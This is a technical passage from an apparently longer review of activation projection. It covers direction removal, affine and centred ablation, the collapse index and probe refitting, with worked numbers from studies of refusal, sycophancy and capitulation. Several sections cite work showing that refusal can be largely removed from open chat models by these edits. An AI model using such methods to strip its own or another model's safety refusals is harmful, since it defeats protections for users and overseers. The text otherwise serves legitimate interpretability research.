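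When the projection removes the same direction at every layer and position, Arditi and colleagues show that editing the model's weights can produce an equivalent result. Studies of side effects in models edited this way are therefore also relevant to the runtime method.

### Changing the strength

A hook can also subtract more or less than the whole component:

h′ = h − s(h·r)r

The number s is the strength. The projection multiplies the component along r by (1 − s) and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. The table shows the results at several strengths for the earlier example, h = (2, 1, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), where the component along r is 2.

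| Strength s | Component afterwards | Edited vector | Effect on the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | (3.2, 2.6, 3) | Doubles it |
| 0.5 | 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 3) | Halves it |
| 1 | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | Removes it |
| 2 | −2 | (−0.4, −2.2, 3) | Reverses it |
| 3 | −4 | (−1.6, −3.8, 3) | Reverses and doubles it |

Negative strengths amplify a behaviour, and Dang and Ngo use them to make models refuse more. Strengths above 1 reverse the component's sign, so they can push different hidden states in opposite directions, whereas additive steering pushes them all the same way. At s = 2, a component of 2 becomes −2 and a component of −1 becomes 1. Using s = 2 to suppress sycophancy more strongly would therefore also move hidden states that leaned towards disagreement to the sycophantic side.

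Strengths other than 1 also compound when the hooks repeat. If no layer writes anything new along r, ten edits at s = 0.5 leave 1/1,024 of the component, so half strength at every layer comes close to full removal. Under the same assumption, two edits at s = 2 cancel each other, and ten edits at s = 3 or s = −1 multiply the component by 1,024. Real layers keep adding to the stream, so these numbers will differ, but a strength chosen for one site can't simply be reused at every site. Compounding doesn't occur at s = 1, because projecting a second time changes nothing. Dang and Ngo avoid compounding by editing only after the last layer, where each token passes through a single edit.

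### Removing several directions together

Removing two directions one after the other generally doesn't remove both completely unless they are perpendicular. For example, let a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1). Removing a from h leaves (0, 1). Removing b from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along a.

1. The component of h along a is 1. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1).
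2. The component of (0, 1) along b is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8b = (0.48, 0.64) leaves (−0.48, 0.36).

The result has no component along b, but it again has a component along a, now −0.48, because b points partly along a. The order also matters, so removing b first and then a leaves (0, −0.12) instead. Repeating the pair of steps shrinks the remainder to 36% of its previous size each time but never brings it to zero.

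Joint removal first replaces b with its component perpendicular to a, which is b − (b·a)a = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length one. Subtracting the components of h along (1, 0) and (0, 1) then leaves (0, 0), because a and b span the whole plane. In a model with hidden states of 2,880 numbers, the same operation would leave 2,878 dimensions untouched.

For longer lists, software usually obtains the perpendicular vectors with a QR decomposition, W = QR, where the columns of W are the directions. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. (The matrix R is unrelated to the direction r.) The part of h inside the subspace is W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh, and *OrthoEraser* (2026) shows that substituting QR for W reduces this to QQᵀh. The edited vector is then h − QQᵀh.

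Joint removal treats every direction on the list as equally unwanted. If two of them are noisy estimates of the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, the second perpendicular vector is the small part of the second estimate that is perpendicular to the first, scaled up to length one. The hooks then delete a dimension that may be mostly noise or may belong to another concept.

### Two removals in the risk-taking study

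*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* shows that results depend heavily on where the subtraction happens. The researchers steered four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. They measured behaviour in two games, in which the player decides how many cards to turn over or how often to pump a balloon, and measured self-report with two questionnaires. The steering directions came from four sources: instructions for a particular game, the model's own choices in the games, descriptions of risk-loving people, and broad personality profiles.

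The researchers then measured how much of a direction's effect remained when other directions were projected out. At each layer, they used a QR decomposition to turn that layer's unwanted directions into perpendicular unit vectors. They removed the subspace spanned by these vectors either from the steering vector before adding it to the model, or from the hidden states at every layer and token while the steered model ran. The table shows the share of each effect that remained after removing other sources that moved the same output.

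| Source of the steering direction | Output | Removal from the steering vector | Removal from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices | Behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

Even if a steering vector has no component along the unwanted directions, later layers may add one in response, and only projecting the hidden states removes it. But this doesn't fully explain the projection's effect. Projecting the task-instruction directions out of the hidden states removed 58–77% of the last two sources' effect on self-report, although steering from those sources had hardly moved the hidden states within the subspace those directions span. The researchers suggest that the model needs this subspace to turn a steering signal into a different numerical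 answer.

Directions that changed behaviour had little in common with those that changed self-report. Projecting one kind out of the other before steering left 92–102% of the effect. Among the self-report directions, removing several together reduced the effect much more than removing them one at a time, which is what the table averages. For descriptions of risk-loving people, 7% of the effect remained after joint removal, compared with 72% after individual removals. For personality profiles, the figures were 33% and 76%. Testing unwanted directions one at a time can therefore miss that an effect depends on the subspace they span together.

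The size of the edit predicted its effect poorly. Projections that shortened a task-instruction vector by 5% removed 59% of its influence on behaviour.

The researchers also built twelve directions for surface cues, such as being told to choose a large number or agreeing with questionnaire items. When they projected these directions out of the steering vectors, 64–66% of the effect on self-report remained for the sources that had an effect. When they projected them out of the hidden states, the effect disappeared (the median was −11%, a slight reversal), while removing twelve random directions left 99%. However, projecting the surface-cue directions out of the hidden states also changed the answers of unsteered models and may have damaged the models' ability to produce numerical answers at all. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that steering works through the surface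 cues.

In a broader check without steering, removing a subspace shifted the answers by more than three log-odds (multiplying or dividing the odds by at least 20) in 6 of 40 combinations of model, questionnaire and subspace. All six involved the same questionnaire, about willingness to take specific risks. Comparing steering up with steering down cancels a constant shift like this, but the full shift would still be present in the answers a user gets from the edited model.

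### Cost, access and reversibility

The projection adds almost no computation, as the count for gpt-oss-120b showed. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) likewise reports that one edit that clamps hidden states in Llama 2 7B takes 0.00013% of the model's computation per token.

Running time depends more on the software. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering. Methods that measure a projection at one layer changed that time by no more than the measurement noise and needed only 0.3 GB of extra memory. The test covered one conversation at a time, not a server handling many users.

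The delay can be noticeable in a smaller, faster model. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) found that editing one layer of a robot-control model added 31 milliseconds to a 127-millisecond call. Nearly all of this was fixed overhead from the hook, since much simpler edits took about as long. Hooks at every layer would probably add that overhead many times over unless the engineer built the projection into the model's own code.

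The harder requirement is access to the hidden states during the computation, which companies that offer models only through an interface do not provide. Jalal-Kamali compared the behaviour of six models from different developers, but could not run the internal experiments on four of them because their weights were unavailable. The risk-taking study used mid-sized open models for the same reason. A developer can apply the method to its own closed models, but outsiders cannot check the result in the same way.

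Detaching the hooks restores the model, but the edit can still affect a conversation already under way. The key-value cache contains keys and values computed from edited vectors until the software clears it and processes the text again. The answers the model wrote under the edit also stay in the conversation and can influence what it writes next.

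## Why projection also changes inputs it was not aimed at

Projecting out a direction r changes every hidden state with a nonzero component along r. Nearly all hidden states have one, even when the input has nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. For example, projecting out a sycophancy direction alters the hidden states the model uses to write a soup recipe, even though the request contains no mistake to agree with. Part of the component along r in these hidden states comes from other concepts, and part comes from a large vector that nearly all hidden states share.

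### Directions that overlap

Let u be the direction of another concept, such as politeness. The dot product h·u, or the reading along u, measures how much politeness a later layer would detect by looking in that direction. After the projection, the reading is

h′·u = h·u − (h·r)(r·u)

If r and u have a cosine of 0.3 and the projection removes 5 units along r, the reading along u falls by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

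Only part of that drop is damage. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of 5 units of sycophancy and 4 units of politeness, h = 5r + 4u. Because the directions overlap, the reading along u is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which overstates the politeness. The component along r is 5 + 1.2 = 6.2, so the projection lowers the reading along u by 1.86, to 3.64. Of this drop, 1.5 was sycophancy that showed up as politeness, and 0.36 was real politeness. A polite answer with no sycophancy, h = 4u, also ends at 3.64. The share of politeness lost depends only on the angle between the directions, so the projection keeps 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the politeness whatever the amount of sycophancy. The effect on later layers may be larger, because they were trained on readings that included the extra 1.5 units.

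In superposition, a network stores more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so some concepts must overlap. Shi and colleagues' definition also requires that a single decoder can recover each concept to a given accuracy. This is possible when concepts are rare and the decoder is nonlinear. In an extreme case, two concepts share one dimension, one pointing along +r and the other along −r. A nonlinear decoder can recover the first from positive values and the second from negative values, as long as the two seldom occur together. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. Projecting out r to remove one concept would also delete the other.

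However, crowding alone need not produce large overlaps. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and projecting out one removes less than a thousandth of the other. A cosine of 0.3 is more likely when the concepts are related or when the contrast examples mixed two concepts. The side effects of overlap should therefore mainly affect behaviours that resemble the target.

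### What clean neurons imply about overlap

Shi and colleagues explain that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts even when no concept directions overlap. For example, if two concepts have the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both concepts. Such polysemantic neurons supplied much of the early evidence for superposition, so that evidence is weaker than it once seemed.

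Recent work also suggests that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than researchers thought. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

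These results concern neurons inside the MLPs, whereas projection edits the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular, even if each has a clear meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise and the stream has a much greater need for compression. She argues for this without measuring it, but it fits the neuron results. Neurons with clear meanings therefore don't make projection more selective. They might make its side effects easier to foresee, since an engineer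 could list the neurons whose output vectors overlap most with r and check what those neurons write.

The calculation with u also assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model on four different tasks, one at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each steered one task but whose sum steered an unrelated one. If ordinary directions behaved like this, removing 2 units from one hidden state and 5 from another could change different behaviours. The experiments show that such vectors can exist, but Hewitt optimised them for these effects and added them instead of projecting them out, so the results don't show how a difference in means usually behaves.

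### Zero is not a neutral value

Suppose ordinary inputs average 2 along r and inputs that trigger sycophancy average 4. Projection sets both to 0, which is typical of neither group. The ordinary inputs needed no correction, but they shift by 2 on average, as much as the original difference between the groups.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, trace the problem to an assumption hidden in the formula, that the zero vector represents the absence of a behaviour. They object that networks usually show some level of most behaviours, and that typical hidden states lie far from zero. Their correction measures each hidden state from a reference point v₀, such as the average hidden state on ordinary inputs:

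1. Write the hidden state as h = v₀ + Δ, where Δ is its displacement from the reference point.
2. Project r out of the displacement only, which leaves Δ − (Δ·r)r.
3. Add the reference point back, which gives h′ = h − (Δ·r)r.
4. Since Δ·r = h·r − v₀·r, write c for the constant v₀·r.

The result is

h′ = h − (h·r − c)r

This edit is affine, meaning it is linear plus a constant. With c = 2, it sets every hidden state's component along r to 2.

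| Component before | After plain projection | After the affine edit | Change from the affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (average target input) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 (average ordinary input) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (another ordinary input) | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The correction leaves the average ordinary input unchanged but still changes individual ones, as the last row shows. If the components of ordinary inputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, plain projection changes them by an average squared distance of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, and the affine edit by 0.25. Replacing the components with any constant other than the mean would not give a smaller value, because the mean minimises the average squared distance.

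The full method of Marshall and colleagues can also set the component to any chosen level. In this example it replaces c with c + α(4 − 2), so α = 0 gives the ordinary average and α = 1 gives the target average. They tested it on refusal in ten open models, editing every token at one layer near the middle of the network. The constant helped most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. This model wrote a string of digits, punctuation marks and word fragments under plain projection, but coherent sentences once the constant was added. The researchers inspected the hidden states and found that plain projection was a far stronger edit in this network than in Llama 2.

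Marshall and colleagues made that comparison on one model and illustrated it with a single pair of answers. They also found that a poor choice of layer could by itself make the model produce nonsense. Arditi and colleagues had used plain projection on 13 transformers without needing a constant, so setting the component to zero seems harmless in some networks and damaging in others. Marshall and colleagues offered no way to tell in advance which networks need the correction.

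### The common mode

Ordinary inputs can have a large average component along r because hidden states cluster around a large vector that nearly all of them share, called the common mode, rather than around zero. Dang and Ngo measured this after the last layer of three models, using ordinary prompts and prompts that chat models usually refuse. The average direction of the ordinary hidden states had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average over both groups.

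The common mode describes where the hidden states are located. Its cosine with the top principal component, the direction in which the states vary most, was only 0.11 to 0.22. The difference-in-means direction almost coincided with that component, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.99. Deleting the top principal component to remove the common mode would therefore delete the signal and leave the common mode in place.

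A few unusually large coordinates don't explain the common mode's overlap with r either. Ten coordinates account for 35% of the average vector's squared length in Qwen2.5-7B and 13% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the overlap is eight times as large in the Llama model.

### Projection after the last layer

Dang and Ngo derived the exact effect of the common mode on the output when the projection comes after the last layer. After that projection, the model only normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to score each token in the vocabulary. A hidden state h has d entries and length |h|.

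1. The normalisation divides h by its root mean square, |h|/√d, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If M combines these constants with the final matrix, then scores(h) = (√d/|h|) Mh.
2. The projection replaces h with h − (h·r)r. Because M is linear, Mh′ = Mh − (h·r)Mr. The vector f = Mr contains one number per token and is the same for every input. Dang and Ngo call it the footprint of the direction.
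3. Let κ be the cosine between h and r, so that h·r = |h|κ.
4. The removed part and the remainder are perpendicular, so the new length is |h′| = |h|√(1 − κ²).
5. Substituting all of this into the formula for the scores gives

scores(h′) = [scores(h) − √d κ f] / √(1 − κ²)

The projection therefore subtracts a fixed list of numbers, scaled by an amount that depends on the input only through κ, from the token scores. The final division rescales all scores by the same factor, so it does not change which token scores highest. If the model samples tokens instead of always taking the top one, the division makes the most likely tokens somewhat more likely.

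The table works through an invented case with d = 4, so that √d = 2. It leaves out the final division.

| Token | Score before | Footprint f | Score if κ = 0.1 | Score if κ = 0.5 | Score if κ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 2 | 4.6 | 3 | 7 |
| No | 4 | −1 | 4.2 | 5 | 3 |
| The | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model still outputs "Yes" at κ = 0.1 but switches to "No" at κ = 0.5. At κ = −0.5, the same projection moves the output further towards "Yes".

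Dang and Ngo checked the formula on eight chat models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used it to predict the first token of each answer from stored hidden states, then ran the edited models to compare. The prediction was right on 96.1% of prompts overall, but on only 82.1% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at least 96.3% in each of the other seven models. This gap is still unexplained. Dang and Ngo link it to what the model writes later in its answers, but later text cannot change the first token.

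### How the common mode changes ordinary text

The formula implies that projection spares an input only if κ is zero. Let m be the unit vector along the common mode, computed from ordinary prompts. Any hidden state is the sum of a part along m and a remainder e perpendicular to it. If λ is the cosine between h and m, then

κ = λ(r·m) + (e·r)/|h|

Over ordinary prompts, the second term averages to zero because m is their average direction, but the first term does not. The average κ on ordinary prompts therefore has size ω times the average λ, where the overlap measure ω is the absolute value of r·m. Changing the strength of the projection cannot fix this bias, because the strength multiplies it on ordinary and target prompts alike.

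In Llama-3.2-3B, ω was 0.44 and κ averaged −0.28 on ordinary prompts. Dividing the magnitude of κ by ω gives an average λ of about 0.64. Dang and Ngo describe λ as close to one, so this model's ordinary hidden states are more scattered than their description suggests. On target prompts, κ averaged 0.32, so plain projection pushed the hidden states of ordinary and target prompts in opposite directions by similar amounts.

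In Gemma-2-9B, with a similar ω of 0.47, κ averaged 0.44 on ordinary prompts and 0.68 on target prompts, so projection pushed both groups strongly in the same direction. The contrast with the Llama models suggests that the sign of r·m, which ω discards, determines the kind of failure. When the sign is positive, the edit is too strong on all prompts. When it is negative, as in the Llama models, the common mode cancels part of the target component, so the edit is too weak on target prompts and has the reverse effect on ordinary ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the footprint lowers the scores of "I" and "cannot" on target prompts, but κ averaged −0.21 on ordinary prompts, so by the formula the edit raises those scores there.

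Before five of the models had generated any text, Dang and Ngo recorded a prediction of each one's category, based on ω alone. They count four of the five predictions as correct, which supports the same conclusion. The four include Llama-3.2-3B, even though they had put it in the category for models whose text collapses and its text didn't collapse under plain projection.

### The collapse index

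A bias on the scores matters little if it is small compared with the differences between the model's own scores. The collapse index compares the two:

β = s√d |κ| σ_f / σ_scores

Here, s is the strength, σ_f is the standard deviation of the footprint across the vocabulary, and σ_scores is the standard deviation of the unedited scores. When β is far below 1, the context still largely determines the next token, but when β is near or above 1, the footprint determines it. Because the footprint never changes, the same few tokens then score highest at every step. In Gemma-2-9B, the footprint raised the scores of "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", which are fragments of computer code and web pages.

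The table gives the average index at full strength. "Centred" refers to a corrected direction without the common mode.

| Model | ω | Target prompts, plain | Target prompts, centred | Ordinary prompts, plain | Ordinary prompts, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
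| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Only Gemma-2-9B under plain projection had an index above 1, and it was the only case where text collapsed often. Dang and Ngo place the threshold for collapse between 0.90 and 1.03, but their test of weaker projections makes a sharp threshold doubtful. At three quarters of full strength, the index for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.77 and a fifth of its outputs collapsed, while Gemma-2-2B reached 0.90 with almost no collapse. The index is a useful warning, but the level at which text breaks down seems to vary between models.

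### Removing the common mode from the direction

Dang and Ngo's correction, Centered Ablation, applies the projection formula to the direction itself:

r_c = r − (r·m)m, rescaled to length one

The model then runs with r_c in place of r. Because r_c is perpendicular to m, the common mode no longer contributes to κ. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average κ rose from −0.28 to 0.00 on ordinary prompts and from 0.32 to 0.58 on target prompts. The gap between the groups hardly changed (0.60 before and 0.58 after), so the correction mostly shifted both averages up by about the same amount, which put the average for ordinary prompts at zero.

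The average must come from ordinary prompts alone. An average over both ordinary and target prompts contains half of the difference between the two groups, so removing it from r also removes much of the signal. When Dang and Ngo simulated using this combined average in a Qwen and a Llama model, the projection changed the next token on at most 7% of target prompts.

### Two ways to move the zero point

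The affine edit also makes the average change to ordinary inputs zero, but it keeps r and subtracts a constant c. The two corrections are closely related because c is the component along r of the average ordinary hidden state. It is therefore large when r overlaps with the common mode and zero when r is perpendicular to that average.

A two-dimensional example shows where they differ. Let the common mode be m = (1, 0) and the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), so that ω = 0.6. The centred direction is then (0, 1). The average ordinary hidden state is (10, 0), which gives c = 6, and the average target hidden state is (13, 4).

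| Hidden state | Plain projection | Affine edit, c = 6 | Centred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average: (10, 0) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Ordinary, longer: (12, 0) | (7.68, −5.76) | (11.28, −0.96) | (12, 0) |
| Target, average: (13, 4) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (13, 0) |

Plain projection moves both averages to the same unusual point. The affine edit moves the target average exactly onto the ordinary one. Projecting out the centred direction leaves the target average longer than the ordinary one, but after the last layer the extra length makes no difference, because (13, 0) and (10, 0) produce the same scores once normalised.

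The second row shows a drawback of the affine edit. This hidden state differs from the ordinary average only in its length along the common mode, but the affine edit removes some of r from it, as it would if the behaviour were present. The extra length has no effect on the edit that uses the centred direction. However, the affine edit removes more from target inputs, here 5 units against 4 for the centred direction. In general, the ratio of these amounts is 1/√(1 − ω²), and a share ω² of the variation in length along the common mode carries over into the affine edit's effect on ordinary inputs.

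Dang and Ngo's measurements are consistent with this. The ratio of the two effects on target prompts was within 0.06 of the predicted value in all eight models. On ordinary prompts, the affine edit's effect varied about twice as much as the centred edit's in Gemma-2-9B, and about equally in the four Qwen models, where ω was small. The affine edit also changed many more answers to ordinary prompts than the centred edit did in three of the four models with ω above 0.3. Gemma-2-2B was the exception, so the overlap doesn't fully explain how many answers each edit changes.

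Part of the affine edit's disadvantage came from where the researchers measured the constant c. They measured it on the last token of the prompt, but the average component differs on the tokens the model writes afterwards. They then compared selectivity, the average κ on target prompts divided by the average size of κ on ordinary generated text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the affine edit scored 3.2 with the original constant and 14.8 with one fitted to generated text. The centred direction scored 28.3 without refitting. An engineer who uses the affine edit should therefore estimate c on the tokens the edit will act on.

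Dang and Ngo tested both corrections after the last layer, so their comparison doesn't show which is better at other layers, including the middle layers where Marshall and colleagues apply theirs. At earlier layers, attention and the MLPs process the edited vectors before the model computes its scores, and no formula as simple as this one describes the result. The derivation also covers only one direction at a time, and the evidence comes from eight fairly small models. Only two of them had the weak-edit problem, and only one collapsed often.

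Some behaviours also can't be controlled with a single direction, even after centring. The bias at each token is proportional to κ, so the projection barely affects a behaviour whose hidden states have only a small κ along every direction that spares ordinary text. Raising the strength increases the bias on the behaviour and any remaining bias on ordinary text by the same factor. Refusal depends on a few tokens at the start of an answer, where κ is large. Dang and Ngo's centred directions had much less effect on the emotional tone of a story, which is spread over the whole text.

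## How much information and behaviour survives the projection

Projecting out r removes a hidden state's component along r, but the network may store the same information elsewhere. Suppose a hidden state records a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the edited vectors can recover y from the second coordinate with no loss of accuracy.

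Suppose a representation encodes y in two coordinates and the projection removes the first. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the second still encodes y. If they use the second, the model's behaviour doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had no use for y. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives this example and shows that the same thing happens in trained networks.

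### Training a new probe on the edited vectors

Jiang's networks had to track one property of a sequence while reading it. In the first task, this was parity, or whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In the second, it was the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, and in the third, the nesting depth of a series of brackets. Jiang trained five kinds of small network on each task, including transformers and Mamba, which carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Each network had four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Jiang trained each kind four times per task, for a total of 60 networks.

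In each network, Jiang trained a probe for the tracked quantity, projected out the probe's direction and trained a second probe on the edited hidden states. The second probe nearly always did as well as the first, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.02 in 58 of the 60 networks. Both probes had an accuracy of 1.000 in a transformer that tracked brackets, and accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a Mamba network that tracked parity. When the quantity had more than two values, the probe used several directions, and removing all of them made no difference either.

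The networks' performance on the tasks varied much more. Deleting the probe's direction reduced their accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by at most 4.9% on parity and rearrangements. The projection had not removed the information in either case, so these results do not show that the networks used nesting depth or that they did not use parity.

Jiang also ran a fairer control that most studies lack, projecting out random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Projecting these out removed at most 0.004 of the accuracy above chance, so the damage on the bracket task was specific to the probe's direction. This shows that the network was sensitive to that direction, but not whether it could have done the task without information about the nesting depth.

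### Iterative nullspace projection

The obvious remedy is to keep deleting directions until a new probe finds nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project the classifier's direction out of every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. The directions collected along the way span the subspace to remove.

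Iterative nullspace projection is named after the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. Each round projects all the vectors into the nullspace of the latest classifier. For h = (y, y), the first round removes the direction (1, 0) and the second removes (0, 1). Every vector is then zero, so a third classifier can't learn anything about y from them.

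The algorithm can delete much more than the concept. In the earlier example, h = (s + n, n), where s was agreement and n was formality. Projecting out the first classifier's direction left (n + s/2, n + s/2). A second classifier can still partly predict s from this, so the next round also removes the direction (1, 1). This leaves (0, 0), so the information about formality is lost too.

For a concept with two values, projecting out the difference in means takes one step. This makes the two group averages equal, so a linear classifier can recover essentially nothing about the concept. When *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compared one such projection with 35 rounds of the iterative algorithm, most of the effects of the 35 rounds appeared after linear classifiers had failed. The iterative algorithm did score better on one test, WEAT, which measures stereotyped word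 associations.

Jiang's experiments removed probe directions, so they don't show that removing a difference-in-means direction leaves as much information behind. Removing that direction should leave less at the layer where an engineer measures it, but not necessarily at other layers, where the concept's direction may be different.

### Erasing a subspace to see whether the model needs it

*Amnesic Probing* used the iterative algorithm to study how BERT uses the information in its hidden states. It deleted the whole subspace for a property, such as part of speech, while the model ran, and measured how much worse the model predicted words. A probe's accuracy at reading a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened word prediction.

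As a control, Jiang repeated this test with a random subspace of the same size, measuring the share of a network's accuracy above chance that each deletion destroyed. On parity and rearrangements, where single directions had seemed almost irrelevant, erasing the original subspace destroyed between 0.78 and 0.98 of that accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Erasing random subspaces destroyed at most 0.039, which shows that the networks did depend on the tracked quantity.

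Two small pretrained language models gave similar results after Jiang fine-tuned them on parity. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 and Mamba-130M lost 0.89, compared with under 0.03 when Jiang removed random subspaces instead. These figures are averages over four runs that differed a lot. They probably understate how much the models depend on the erased subspace, because the erasure was often incomplete. Jiang removed up to 256 of the 768 dimensions, but new probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models.

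On the bracket task, the algorithm removed its limit of 100 directions from a space of 128 without erasing the nesting depth. Even removing 100 random directions destroyed between 0.31 and 0.64 of the accuracy above chance. The comparison was clearer with only 32 directions, at least for transformers, which lost 0.83 when Jiang removed probe directions and 0.04 when the directions were random. Removing this many directions to erase a concept is useful as an experiment, but it deletes a large part of the residual stream, so it is hardly a practical way to adjust a chat model.

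Jiang also found that projection does the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe works best. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction reduced performance most, by 30.2 percentage points, four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, deletion reduced performance by 0.67 points at the last layer and by 46.3 points four layers earlier. An engineer who picks the layer by probe accuracy may therefore edit a layer that is too late in the model.

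### What nonlinear readers can still recover

Even when every linear classifier fails, the information may be intact. Let y and c each be either 1 or −1, and let the hidden state be

h = (c, yc)

When y = 1, the hidden state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When y = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If both values of c are equally common, both groups average to (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. Iterative nullspace projection would stop at the first step because its classifier would fail. But the product of the two coordinates is yc² = y, so any component that can multiply them can recover y perfectly. The MLP in a transformer layer can approximate such products.

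*Shaping & Monitoring* found something similar in an experiment with bird photographs. The researchers trained an image model, DINOv2, while LEACE removed the linear trace of the background (land or water) at one layer. A new linear probe at that layer then scored an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had made the average representations for land and water equal, but the two groups still spread out in different directions, like the two diagonals in the example.

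It is hard to ensure that no nonlinear classifier can recover the removed information. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues in which protection against one nonlinear classifier did not extend to another. One of Jiang's own Mamba networks shows that information a linear probe misses can still matter for performance. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe predicted parity with an accuracy of only 0.514, but the network solved the task as well as before.

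### Behaviours that shrank a lot

A behaviour can disappear even when the information behind it survives, because the later layers may be unable to use that information in its remaining form. Arditi and colleagues, for example, showed that refusal could be largely removed from open chat models. The best-controlled experiment on a harmless behaviour is Jalal-Kamali's, which studied requests for clarification in Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts asked for something with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, and the model often replied with a question instead of doing the task.

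Projecting out the direction removed most of these requests, while random directions left their number almost unchanged. On one half of the prompts, the count fell from 21 to 9, with 14 prompts no longer producing a request and 2 starting to. On the other half, it fell from 23 to 5, with 18 prompts stopping and none starting. About a third as many requests still remained overall, and all the evidence comes from one model.

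### Yielding to pushback

Researchers found no direction for giving in to objections in two very small models, but have since found one in larger models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 568 trivia questions and responded to the answers with four kinds of objection, each in five wordings. As before, they required a score of at least 0.70 on held-out questions. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached it.

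They then projected the direction out at every layer of three models and counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | Score on held-out questions | Switches without the projection | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
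| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

The projection removed about a quarter of the switches in Qwen2.5-7B and had no clear effect in the other two models. The share of answers in which the 7B model committed to nothing stayed about the same (2.0% before and 1.5% after), so evasiveness does not explain the drop. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the score on held-out questions, not statistical significance, predicts whether removing a direction will change behaviour. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the direction was clearly distinguishable from noise, but removing it had no measurable effect.

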